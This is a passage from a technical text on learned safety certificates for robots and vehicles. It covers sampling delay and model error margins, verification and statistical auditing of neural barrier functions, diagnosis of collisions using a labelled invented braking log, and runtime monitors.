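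Simulated labels for a network can avoid both this caution and the missed collisions. Without a disturbance, the value with held inputs satisfies

$$V(x_k)=\max_{u}\ \min\Big\{\min_{0\le s\le\Delta t}c(x(s)),\ V(x_{k+1})\Big\},$$

where the inner minimum covers the whole period but the next value counts only at its end. A label generator can approximate the inner minimum with several smaller steps per held input.

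On a grid, the method scales poorly with the number of state variables, as grid-based reachability methods usually do. Mitchell and colleagues used 60 to 200 grid points per state variable, and three to seven values of the held input were enough in their examples. They note that their numerical solver doesn't preserve the guarantee of the exact method. For linear systems, their ellipsoidal version scales much better, and *Computing Safe Sets of Linear Sampled-Data Systems* applies scalable reachability methods to a platoon of vehicles.

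### Delay and wrong dynamics use the same margin

A delay $\ell$ between reading the state and changing the acceleration extends the time for which an old command acts. For a switching filter, the threshold becomes

$$2v(\Delta t+\ell)+2(\Delta t+\ell)^2.$$

At 4 m/s with a 0.1 s period, a delay of 0.05 s raises the required margin from 0.82 m to about 1.25 m. A missed update acts as a 0.1 s delay and raises the margin to 1.68 m. If the delay is constant, the filter can simulate the commands it has already sent and evaluate the certificate at the state where the new command will take effect. The margin then has to cover only variation in the delay and errors in that prediction. Where the certificate relies on a backup controller, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the safe set using a backup whose commands are also held between updates.

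An error in the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.8 m/s² instead of 2, perhaps because the vehicle carries a load. Under full braking, $V$ no longer stays constant but falls at

$$\dot V=-v+\frac v2\times1.8=-0.1\,v.$$

Stopping from 4 m/s takes the vehicle 4.44 m instead of 4 m, and the extra 0.44 m is a tenth of the distance it covers. Every state between these two distances is therefore false-safe at that speed.

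Schoellig and colleagues describe how a safety analysis can treat such errors as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. With a bound, the engineer assumes the weakest plausible brakes and trains the certificate on $d-v^2/3.6$. This adds 0.44 m to the required distance at 4 m/s and nothing at rest. A probabilistic model can give a smaller margin, but the safety claim then holds only with some probability, and only if the model describes the error correctly.

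Holding the input between samples and model error both use up the same surplus. Take a barrier with $\eta=4$ m/s² and a surplus of $m=0.4$ m/s. With an exact model, the limit $2m/\eta$ allows a sampling period of 0.2 s. If the brakes are 5% weak and the barrier's slope with respect to speed is −2, the model error uses 0.2 m/s of the surplus and the longest allowable period drops to 0.1 s. An engineer who sets one margin for sampling and reuses it for model error has counted it twice. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Zhang and Clark, 2021) treats held inputs and unknown dynamics together.

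### ConDR's test with wrong speeds

ConDR, which trains toward a residual of at least $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, builds such a surplus into a learned certificate. Givens and colleagues prove how much model error it can absorb. Let $\hat H$ be the Hamiltonian of the model used in training and $H$ that of the real system, both taken at the certificate's own gradient. Suppose that $\hat V\le c$, that the residual under $\hat H$ is at least $\varepsilon$, and that $H$ and $\hat H$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Then

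$$H-\partial_\tau\hat V=(\hat H-\partial_\tau\hat V)+(H-\hat H)\ \ge\ \varepsilon-\varepsilon=0,$$

so $\hat V$ is a subsolution for the real system too, and accepts none of its unsafe states.

For the weak brakes, the two Hamiltonians differ by $0.1v$ where the slope is $-v/2$, or 0.4 m/s at 4 m/s. A uniform $\varepsilon$ that covers this difference over a horizon of 2.5 s could remove up to 1 m of safe distance, compared with 0.44 m for a certificate trained on the weaker brakes. The uniform margin removes more because it also applies at low speeds, but the engineer doesn't have to know which part of the model is wrong.

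Givens and colleagues tested this on the pursuit problems Air3D and Air6D. They made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction $M$, while the filter kept using the original speeds. They trained separate networks with $\varepsilon$ equal to 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, using five seeds for 0.02 and three for each of the other values. The collision rate of each version stayed about level until $M$ roughly reached $\varepsilon$, and then rose. With $\varepsilon=0$, performance deteriorated almost as fast as DeepReach's. Increasing $\varepsilon$ reduced accuracy, as the overlap with the true backward reachable tube fell roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

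The collision rate is level but not zero. These runs began in unverified states, and ConDR collides from some of them even with the correct speeds. The theorem also requires the residual to reach $\varepsilon$ at every state, which training doesn't ensure.

The match between $M$ and $\varepsilon$ is an experimental finding about these two systems. $M$ is a fraction of a speed, and $\varepsilon$ is a rate of change of the certificate. If both aircraft fly at speed $s$ and the pursuer is directly behind, the closing speed rises by $2sM$. If the certificate also changes by one unit per unit of distance, the theorem covers $M$ only up to $\varepsilon/(2s)$. For another vehicle, an engineer would have to calculate the difference between the Hamiltonians from the likely model errors and the learned gradients, and use it to choose $\varepsilon$.

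## Verifying and correcting a certificate before use

A solver can sometimes prove that a finished certificate is valid at every state, but so far only for small networks. For larger ones, an auditor has to sample states and bound how often the certificate is wrong. If either check finds errors, the engineer can raise the threshold or retrain the network, and then has to check the result again.

### Checking a ReLU barrier piece by piece

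A verifier can check the flat pieces of a ReLU network one at a time. The following barrier for the braking vehicle has five neurons and covers speeds up to 5 m/s:

$$h=d-\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-4)\big].$$

Between 3 and 4 m/s, four neurons are active, so the slope with respect to speed is −2. Full braking then changes $h$ at the rate $-v+4$, which is never negative on that piece. The same check succeeds on the other pieces, and at each kink full braking works for the pieces on both sides. The barrier is therefore valid, although it requires 5 m for stopping from 4 m/s, 1 m more than necessary.

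If the first neuron's weight is reduced from ½ to ¼, the required distance equals the true stopping distance at whole-number speeds and slightly exceeds it in between, so the certificate still accepts no unsafe state. But between 3 and 4 m/s, full braking gives $-v+3.5$, which is negative above 3.5 m/s. A verifier would reject this network and might return the state at 3.9 m/s and 3.825 m as a counterexample, even though the vehicle can stop from there in 3.80 m. So a counterexample to the barrier condition is not always a false-safe state.

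*SEEV* automates this check for networks with many more pieces:

1. It takes one state with a positive output and one with a negative output, and bisects the line between them until it finds a piece that contains part of the boundary $h=0$.
2. It switches the neurons of that piece on or off one at a time. A linear program determines whether each neighbouring piece also meets the boundary. The search continues from every new piece until it finds no more.
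3. On each boundary piece, it checks that the boundary contains no failure state and that some permitted input keeps $h$ from falling.
4. It then checks the kinks where boundary pieces meet, which need the stricter condition for ReLU barriers.

Quick tests that are sufficient but not necessary come first, and a slower nonlinear solver handles only the pieces that fail them.

The search follows one connected stretch of boundary, so it may never reach a separate region where the network also returns positive values, such as a gravel shoulder missing from its training data. A filter that checks only the sign of $h$ would accept states there. The proof also covers only the boundary, so a CBF-QP with a particular $\alpha$ may still be infeasible at some states inside the set.

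| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | Time, *SEEV* | Time, earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | 2 of 512 neurons | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| Eighth-order system | 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

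Verification time depends more on the number of boundary pieces than on the number of neurons. The two largest systems in the table have linear dynamics, which makes the check on each piece much easier, and the eighth-order system has no control input. These times are therefore weak evidence of how long verification would take for a nonlinear quadrotor.

The number of pieces can grow quickly with the size of the network. For the spacecraft, a network with two layers of 8 neurons had 2,868 boundary pieces. With two layers of 16, the enumeration timed out. On the network with four layers of 8, adding a training loss that encourages nearby boundary states to activate the same neurons reduced the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627, without reducing the share of the safe region that the certificate accepts. On the network with two layers of 16, even the strongest setting of this loss left 13,930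 pieces.

For a fixed controller, Ren and colleagues give a condition that avoids enumerating kinks. The condition is necessary and sufficient, so a violation proves that the set is not invariant. Violating a condition that is only sufficient doesn't prove this, because a valid barrier may also violate it.

### Bounds for other networks

Smooth networks have no linear pieces to enumerate. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the state space into small cells. In each cell, the method calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the dynamics, then combines them into a lower bound on the left side of the barrier condition. If this bound is non-negative, the condition holds throughout the cell. Otherwise, the method splits the cell and repeats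 the calculation on the smaller cells. It accounts for input limits, checks the interior of the claimed safe set as well as its boundary, and handles larger networks than general-purpose solvers can.

The verifier uses conservative bounds, so it may reject a valid certificate. For example, at speeds between 3.9 and 4 m/s, the slope of the braking vehicle's exact value function with respect to speed is between −1.95 and −2. A verifier that bounds speed and slope separately can only show that $H\ge-4+2\times1.95=-0.1$ under full braking, although the true value is exactly 0. Halving the speed interval raises the bound to −0.05, but no amount of splitting brings it to zero. Linear bounds are tighter because they account for how the slope depends on speed, but for most networks they are still somewhat loose. A certificate trained to satisfy the barrier condition with a small margin is therefore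 much easier to verify than one that satisfies it with equality.

Verification can also be part of training. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the loss covers whole sets of states instead of individual samples, so the barrier is valid once training converges and needs no separate check. The networks in its architecture comparison have only five to ten neurons per layer. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) looks for the part of the state space where a shallow network is provably a barrier, so a certificate that fails elsewhere can still be used there.

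Recent work on realistic quadrotor models still relies on sampling to check barriers. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) trained a barrier for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, using coordinates relative to a single obstacle. They proved that a barrier valid in these coordinates is also valid for every obstacle of the same kind on any map. However, they checked their barrier only on sampled states and small boxes, and described the result as a statistical estimate.

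### Proving an error bound for a value function

A learned value function's error is at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\tau$ if its residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ in size and its terminal mismatch is at most $\varepsilon_1$, as explained in the discussion of kinks. Raising the threshold by this amount removes every false-safe state, provided that both limits hold everywhere.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* uses the solver dReal to prove that both limits hold. dReal takes the network, its derivatives and the dynamics as formulas and searches for a state and time that violate either limit. It works to a small numerical tolerance, so a counterexample may be spurious, but if dReal proves that none exists, the limits hold exactly. The method works with smooth activations and nonlinear dynamics, but the formulas get harder to solve with every added neuron.

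The worked example uses the braking vehicle's dynamics and a one-second horizon. Its network has a single hidden layer of 16 sine neurons and is meant to predict which states the system can reach from a given starting set. The solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes, but found a counterexample to a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds. After three minutes of further training, the network passed at 0.27 and then, after another 92 minutes, at 0.243. At 0.219 the solver found a new counterexample, and further training could not reduce the error enough.

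The function that describes the starting set is never below −0.5, so an error of 0.243 is large. An exact proof can leave an engineer with a very cautious certificate.

### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Rollouts need only a simulator, so they work for networks and systems of any size. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use them to choose a level shift:

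1. Draw $N$ random states and simulate each under the learned evasive policy.
2. Find the failed rollout whose starting state has the highest learned value, and raise the threshold to that value.
3. Draw $N$ new states from above the threshold and repeat until none of them fails.

This is an example of *scenario optimization*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample. Here the condition is that no failed state may lie above the threshold. If the procedure ends with

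$$N\ \ge\ \frac2\varepsilon\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+1\Big),$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the accepted states are unsafe. Lin and Bansal used $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, which gives $N=75{,}683$. The confidence level costs little because it enters only through a logarithm.

The procedure works well on the braking certificate that is 10 cm too high. In the 100 m box, the first batch contains about 70 false-safe states, with learned values spread from 0 to 0.1 m. The highest value is usually within 2 mm of 0.1 m, so the first shift removes nearly the whole false-safe strip. After another round or two, the remaining strip is typically about a millimetre wide.

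In tests by Lin and Bansal, the procedure usually ended after three or four rounds. For a well-trained Dubins car network, it set the threshold slightly below zero, which enlarged the claimed safe set. For the system of three vehicles with nine state variables, it removed 26% of the learned safe set. Five of a million accepted states failed in a fresh test.

Errors in one region can make the shift too large everywhere else. Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained a Dubins car network, and most of its errors occurred near one heading. The procedure raised the threshold to 0.37 at every heading, although the network was almost accurate at some of them. They then trained a second network on a million rollouts to predict where the errors were, divided the states into ten groups by its output, and shifted each group separately. This increased the accepted volume by 35%. The second network doesn't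 have to be accurate, because each group goes through its own test.

### Allowing some failures

A threshold that excludes every observed failure can be very cautious. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow $k$ failures among $N$ rollouts. With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the accepted states are unsafe if

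$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom Ni\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \beta.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound from earlier, written out in full. For the three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the accepted volume from 56% to 81% of the state space, but made the permitted failure rate 26 times as high.

*Conformal prediction* leads to the same formula by ranking scores. It gives each state a score that is higher when its rollout comes closer to failure, then sorts the scores of $N$ sampled states from lowest to highest. A new state drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking. With nine scores, for example, the tenth exceeds them all with probability 1/10. The new state's score is at most the $m$-th lowest sampled score with probability at least $m/(N+1)$.

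That probability is an average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. The share of states below the score at rank $m$ varies from sample to sample, following a Beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $N+1-m$. The auditor picks a rank high enough for the share to reach the required level with the required confidence. If $k$ rollouts fail, the rank is $N-k$, and the calculation reduces to the inequality above. Lin and Bansal prove in general that this kind of conformal prediction is a form of scenario optimization, so using both provides no additional evidence.

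### ConDR's bound on the residual

Givens and colleagues avoid rollouts by sampling the equation residual. Suppose that $\hat V\le c$ and that the residual is never below $-\delta$. Subtracting $\delta\tau$ from the certificate raises its residual by $\delta$, which makes it a subsolution. Therefore

$$\hat V-\delta\tau\le V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat V\le V+\delta\tau.$$

Over a horizon of $T$ seconds, a threshold of $\delta T$ excludes every unsafe state.

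For example, a certificate that counts only 95% of the braking distance has a residual of $-0.05v$. At speeds up to 5 m/s, $\delta$ is 0.25 m/s, and over 2.5 seconds the threshold becomes 0.625 m. The actual error is only 0.31 m at 5 m/s and about 1 cm at 1 m/s. The formula is conservative because it applies the worst residual over the whole horizon. Shifting the level does not correct the slope, so a CBF-QP can still be infeasible at the new boundary.

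Givens and colleagues chose $\delta$ so that, with 99.9% confidence, the residual stays above $-\delta$ on at least 99% of the sampling distribution. No finite sample can show that it does so everywhere. They drew 200,000 random pairs of state and remaining time, measured how far each violated either subsolution inequality, and sorted the violations from smallest to largest. They set $\delta$ to the violation at rank 198,137, which leaves 1,863 larger ones. If more than 1% of the sampling distribution exceeded $\delta$, the expected number of larger violations would be above 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and a count of 1,863 or lower would occur at most about once in a thousand samples.

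| System | $\delta$, DeepReach | $\delta$, ConDR | Unsafe volume after shift, DeepReach | Unsafe volume after shift, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 0.018 | 0.004 | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Air6D | 0.056 | 0.033 | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 0.083 | 0.054 | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 0.231 | 0.158 | 12.4% | 7.1% |

On the nine-variable system, DeepReach rejects 37.9% of the box after the shift and ConDR rejects 24.7%. Part of this gap arises because DeepReach lacks ConDR's cap $\hat V\le c$ and so needs an additional shift of $\delta$. Over the one-second horizon, DeepReach's threshold is $2\times0.083=0.166$, three times ConDR's 0.054, although its $\delta$ is only 1.5 times as large. Adding the cap to DeepReach would halve its shift if its residuals stayed the same.

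On Air6D, this correction removes much more of the box than it needs to. Before the shift, ConDR rejects about 8.0% of the box, and its false-safe states fill only about 0.004%. The shift increases the rejected volume to 9.4%, another 1.4% of the box.

### Why the remaining 1% matters

A residual bound that covers 99% of the samples doesn't mean that 99% of the accepted states are safe. In the false-ridge example from the section on kinks, a vehicle without brakes approaches a long wall at 1 m/s, and the function $W=d-\min(\tau,|y|)$ violates the equation only along the line $y=0$. If the network rounds the ridge over 1 mm in a box 2 m wide, about 0.05% of the samples land on it. The 99% bound is then zero, so the correction doesn't shift the certificate.

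With one second remaining, every state less than 1 m from the wall is unsafe. But $W$ accepts a state whenever $d\ge|y|$, so it accepts half of the states with $d$ and $|y|$ below 1 m. Rollouts would reveal this error at once, since every rollout from an accepted state in that region ends in a collision. An auditor who uses a residual bound should therefore run some rollouts too.

Rollout bounds have a different weakness, which comes from how the starting states are chosen. In the 100 m box, the certificate that is 10 cm too high has a false-safe rate of 0.09%, so it passes a test that allows 0.2%. But if a driver holds the throttle down on the way to the wall, a switching filter doesn't intervene until the learned value reaches zero, which is 10 cm too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at 0.63 m/s. This happens on every such approach, even though uniform sampling rarely picks a state in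 the false-safe strip.

An engineer can instead record the states where the filter intervenes, in simulation or supervised driving, and apply the same formula to fresh samples from that distribution. The acceptable failure rate still depends on how often the filter intervenes. If it intervenes in 1,000 separate situations a day and 0.1% of them start from a false-safe state, the robot fails about once a day.

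### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining can correct the shape of a certificate where it is wrong, which a level shift cannot do. In the usual loop, a learner trains a network on samples, and a solver either proves the network valid or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its data. This loop goes back at least to *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020). A network can learn one extra point without improving around it, so *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) adds several points near each counterexample.

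Counterexamples help considerably. In 24 training runs on two systems, with at most 50 passes through the data, *SEEV* produced one verified barrier without counterexamples and 12 with them, so half of the runs with them still failed.

One reason is that correcting one state changes the output at others. Suppose a simple certificate for the braking vehicle requires a distance of $pv+q$, with $p=1$ and $q=0.5$. At 5 m/s it requires 5.5 m, but stopping takes 6.25 m, so the solver returns a counterexample. Retraining might then give $1.5v-1.25$. The new distance is correct at 5 m/s but too short below 1 m/s, where the old one was sufficient. At 0.9 m/s it is 10 cm, although the vehicle needs 20 cm to stop.

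In this example the loop can still finish. Each counterexample rules out some pairs $(p,q)$, and the pairs that remain form a convex region. After a counterexample at rest and another at 5 m/s, the only pairs left, such as $p=1.25$ and $q=0$, require enough distance at every speed in between.

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, apply this idea to neural networks. They first train the whole network, then freeze everything except the last linear layer. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed functions, so each barrier condition at a given state is a linear inequality in the weights. The algorithm picks weights near the centre of the region that earlier counterexamples haven't ruled out, so each new counterexample removes a substantial part of that region. If the frozen functions can form a valid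 barrier, the algorithm finds one in finitely many steps. If they can't, the engineer has to retrain the earlier layers, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The proof applies to discrete-time systems with a fixed control policy. If the controller can choose its input, the set of valid weights may not be convex. Two valid barriers can rely on opposite manoeuvres, and their average may permit neither, as the post example showed.

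### Volume lost by shifting and by retraining

A value network can also be retrained before a level shift. Lin and Bansal simulated the learned policy from many states and retrained the network on the worst margin in each rollout, weighting overestimates 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. They then used new samples to choose the threshold so that at most 0.01% of the accepted states could be unsafe.

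| System | State variables | Accepted volume, shift only | Accepted volume, retraining and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

All the rows require the same level of safety, so the larger volume is a real gain, though a small one where the original network was already good. In the last row, no threshold on the original network met the requirement, although its policy landed the rocket safely from at least 19% of the states. The network's values were wrong, and shifting the threshold can't correct a network that ranks unsafe states above safe ones.

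Trying the shift first makes sense because it takes little work and is easy to check. If it removes too much volume, the engineer can look at where the failed rollouts started. If they started mostly in one region, a separate shift there or more training data may help. If they started at high learned values throughout the box, retraining is needed. In Lin and Bansal's method, the evasive input must still come from the original network after the shift, because the rollouts tested that policy. If retraining changes the policy, the old rollouts no longer count as evidence.

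### What every check assumes

All these methods check a model of the vehicle, so a proof for brakes that deliver 2 m/s² doesn't cover brakes that deliver 1.8 m/s². Lin and Bansal use rollouts without disturbances and leave the worst-case disturbance to future work.

The failure set must also be specified correctly. If $c$ measures the distance to a wall from a sensor mounted 30 cm behind the front bumper, a verified certificate still lets the vehicle hit the wall. No solver can detect this error, because it takes the definition of $c$ as given.

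A verified certificate doesn't guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. *SEEV* proves that a suitable input exists at each boundary state, but the deployed filter still has to find it, including at kinks in the certificate, where an ordinary CBF-QP may fail to find it. Rollouts under the evasive policy, like those of Lin and Bansal, don't test this filter either. Bhave and Khound note that their quadrotor controller includes discrete-time safeguards that their theorem doesn't cover, and that the guarantee ends when the state leaves the region they checked.

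Finally, the network on the vehicle may use less precise arithmetic than the version the auditor verified. Suppose an engineer compresses the network to 256 output levels covering 100 m. The levels are 0.39 m apart, and rounding to the nearest one can overstate the value by almost 0.2 m. A state with a true value of −0.15 m then rounds to 0 and counts as safe, even if the original network was exact. The engineer can either verify the compressed network or raise the threshold by one level, to 0.39 m.

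## Finding the cause of a safety violation

A vehicle can hit the wall even after its certificate has passed every check. The vehicle may have been in a false-safe state, or the certificate may have been right and the vehicle lost its margin through slow updates or weak brakes. These causes require different repairs, so an engineer needs to find the cause before changing anything.

The first thing to check in the log is which value became negative. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor flew through a cluttered hallway without violating any of its original constraints, but the single barrier that combined them dipped slightly below zero. The quadrotor had lost some margin but had not collided with anything. A collision while the certificate is positive suggests that the constraint function left something out. For example, *Your Model Already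 Knows* (2026) describes a filter for robot arms that protects only an ellipsoid around the end of the arm, so the elbow and upper arm occasionally hit things.

### Tests that separate the causes

The tests should start from the moment when the filter first changed the command, or should have changed it. By the time of the collision, no policy can prevent it, and the barrier condition usually fails whatever the original cause. The engineer also needs a simulation, fitted to the log, that reproduces the violation, because without one a replay that ends safely is not evidence about the cause.

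1. **Search for an escape from the logged state, using the training model.** The tree search of Derajić and colleagues can do this, with a longer look-ahead and finer steps than the training labels used, so that it doesn't repeat their errors. Its branch-and-bound version makes several passes. Since the worst margin of a partial trajectory can't improve later, each pass discards any that is already no better than the best complete one found so far. This makes room for manoeuvres that earlier passes dropped. Repeating the search along the log shows when the last known escape disappeared.
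2. **Replay the run with a shorter control period, then with the training model, then with both.** The first replay tests the sampling time and the second tests the dynamics. Running all the combinations shows whether the two causes acted together.
3. **Calculate the smallest slack that any permitted input needs.** This separates an infeasible barrier condition from a slack penalty that was too low.
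4. **Try a different policy from the same state.** If it succeeds where the filter's own evasive input failed, the learned gradient or the filter's rule is at fault.
5. **Measure the distance to the training data.** The engineer can divide each variable by its spread in the data and compare the distance to the nearest sample with the usual distance for held-out states. A large distance is only a clue, because the network may still be right there. Adding correct labels nearby and retraining is a stronger test.

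| Cause | Escape in the training model? | Replay that avoids the violation | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | No | None | A longer look-ahead changes the label to "unsafe" |
| Error at the boundary | No | None | The label is "unsafe", but the output is slightly positive |
| Missing coverage | Either | None, or a different policy | The state is far from every training sample |
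| Wrong gradient | Yes | A different policy | The output rises under an input that makes matters worse |
| Actuator limits or conflicting constraints | Yes | A backup policy | The smallest possible slack is positive |
| Slack penalty too low | Yes | The hard constraint | The logged slack is positive, but the smallest possible slack is zero |
| Control period too long | Yes | A shorter period | The condition holds at an update and fails before the next |
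| Wrong dynamics or delay | Yes | The training model | The certificate falls faster than the model predicts |
| Perception error | Yes, on the logged map | None until the map is corrected | The certificate jumps when the map changes |

A search that finds no escape may have missed one, so a "no" in the second column is weaker evidence than a "yes".

### An invented braking log

The following log is invented. The learned certificate matches the exact value function at speeds up to 5 m/s. A switching filter updates every 0.1 s and brakes fully whenever the certificate is below 1 m. The engineer chose that threshold because one period of full throttle at 4 m/s uses up 0.82 m. The driver holds the throttle down.

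| Time | Distance | Speed | Certificate | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 5.02 m | 4.0 m/s | +1.02 m | +2 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 4.61 m | 4.2 m/s | +0.20 m | −2 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 2.74 m | 3.3 m/s | +0.01 m | −2 m/s² |
| 1.1 s | 1.31 m | 2.4 m/s | −0.13 m | −2 m/s² |
| 1.6 s | 0.34 m | 1.5 m/s | −0.23 m | −2 m/s² |
| 1.87 s | 0 m | 1.0 m/s | −0.26 m | −2 m/s² |

In the training model, full braking from the state in the second row takes 4.41 m and the vehicle has 4.61 m available, so the certificate correctly classified the state as safe for that model. The speed never left the training range, and full braking satisfied the barrier condition at 0.1 s. The condition fails once the certificate is negative, because the certificate would then have to rise, but that failure is a consequence of the earlier loss of safety.

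While the brakes are on, the speed falls by 0.9 m/s every half second, so the brakes deliver 1.8 m/s² instead of 2. A simulation with these weaker brakes reproduces the crash. The four replays give:

| Brakes | Period 0.1 s | Period 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s², as logged | Hits the wall at 1.0 m/s | Stops 0.49 m from the wall |
| 2 m/s², as in training | Stops 0.20 m from the wall | Stops 0.94 m from the wall |

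Either change alone prevents the crash. An engineer who ran only one of these replays would have blamed only the brakes or only the controller. At 4 m/s, the threshold left 0.18 m for everything except sampling, but the weak brakes needed 0.49 m.

Trying a different policy shows when the vehicle could no longer avoid the wall. With the weak brakes, full braking from the first row still stops it 0.58 m from the wall, but full braking from the second row cannot stop it in time. With the same control period and brakes, the threshold at 4 m/s has to be at least 1.31 m.

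### Violations on real robots

Derajić and colleagues tested their certificate on a delivery robot in ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately stepped into its path. The robot had no collisions, but in the trial they describe in detail, the certificate's value became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed.

The paper gives several reasons for the safety violations. The certificate assumes ideal motion, whereas the real robot's wheels slip in turns and its velocity controller takes time to respond. The pedestrian estimates are noisy and slightly late, and people don't walk at exactly constant velocity. The filter also holds each command until its next update. To allow for these effects, the training used radii for the robot and the pedestrians that were 5 cm larger than the real ones. This buffer is small, since a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5 cm in about 0.03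 s.

These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much each contributed. It also rules out infeasibility because the program always had a solution, but the slack variable guaranteed one. Derajić and colleagues explain that the slack is there for cases where a newly detected pedestrian leaves no input that satisfies the barrier condition. Calculating the smallest possible slack from the log would show whether this happened.

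Ten trials without a collision are also weak evidence of a low collision rate. If the trials were independent, the true rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%, at 95% confidence.

*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports a similar dip on its ground robot and attributes it to model mismatch and measurement noise. The control period is an unlikely cause because the filter ran at 200 Hz, so it held each command for only 5 ms. A small buffer again prevented collisions.

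The racing car in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* had a delay of about 50 ms, during which it could travel 7.5 cm at its top speed of 1.5 m/s. Feng and colleagues had trained its certificate against sideways drift and weakened controls. The car completed ten laps without a collision when it used the safety filter, but collided three times in the first lap without it. Laps by one car on one track are hardly independent, so they support an even weaker claim than ten separate trials would.

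*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports collisions in real-world tests of a learned safety filter. The filter is a network whose only inputs are camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. It learned by imitating a conventional CBF-QP that had access to simulator data. In tests among people, the robot collided in 51 of 90 runs without the filter and 19 of 90 with it. Of those 19 collisions, nine were with static obstacles and ten with people. The paper doesn't trace the cause of each one.

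Its simulations isolate one cause. The teacher normally adds a margin for uncertainty about a person's velocity. Removing that margin raised collisions with people from 7.3% to 12.1% of runs for the teacher and from 10.8% to 15.3% for the camera-based filter. According to the paper, the barrier then relies on an old velocity estimate, so a person who changes pace out of view can get too close before the filter reacts. The teacher's 7.3% can't come from imitation errors, because the teacher doesn't imitate anything. Better imitation alone therefore probably wouldn't prevent most of the camera-based filter's collisions with people.

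*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) attributes a four-legged robot's occasional collisions in tests before the hardware trials to rare violations of the assumptions behind its reachability analysis. The hardware trials included slippery ground and people pushing the robot, both useful for testing such assumptions.

### Monitors that run on the vehicle

Some of these tests can run during operation. A monitor can help prevent a collision only if it raises an alarm while the system can still avoid the collision.

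One kind of monitor tracks the parts of the boundary that a verifier couldn't certify. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) trained barriers for neural driving controllers and divided the area around the boundary into cells. They certified a cell if bounds on the network's slope and the vehicle's motion showed that the barrier was rising throughout it. They certified 99.05% of the boundary for a simple vehicle model, 86.4% for a model with sideways slip and 91.14% for a detailed racing simulator. Their monitor calculates which states could reach an uncertified gap within 50 time steps on the worst possible curve, so that a human can take over before the vehicle gets there.

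This warning comes early, but it depends on the certified part being correct. For the two harder simulations, the barrier used only the distance and angle from the track, and the method filled in the other variables from similar recorded states. The percentages also measure area rather than risk, so a controller that often steers toward a small gap may still leave the safe set often.

A second kind of monitor checks the barrier condition as the vehicle moves. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) estimate the barrier's rate of change from two successive states, so the result comes one update late. Another version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur, assuming a limit on the system's acceleration.

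They tested both on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original barrier satisfied its rate condition only 45% of the time, although the drone kept clear of the others 94% of the time, so an alarm for every violation would have sounded more than half the time. The flagged states were more useful for retraining than as alarms. After retraining with the first monitor, the barrier satisfied its rate condition 91% of the time and the drone kept clear 99.1% of the time. Retraining only on states where the drone had already failed kept it clear 96.6% of the time.

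Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit false alarms by accumulating evidence. In their convention, the barrier $B$ is at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value must not rise. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each step by

$$1+\lambda\,\big(B(x_{k+1})-B(x_k)\big),$$

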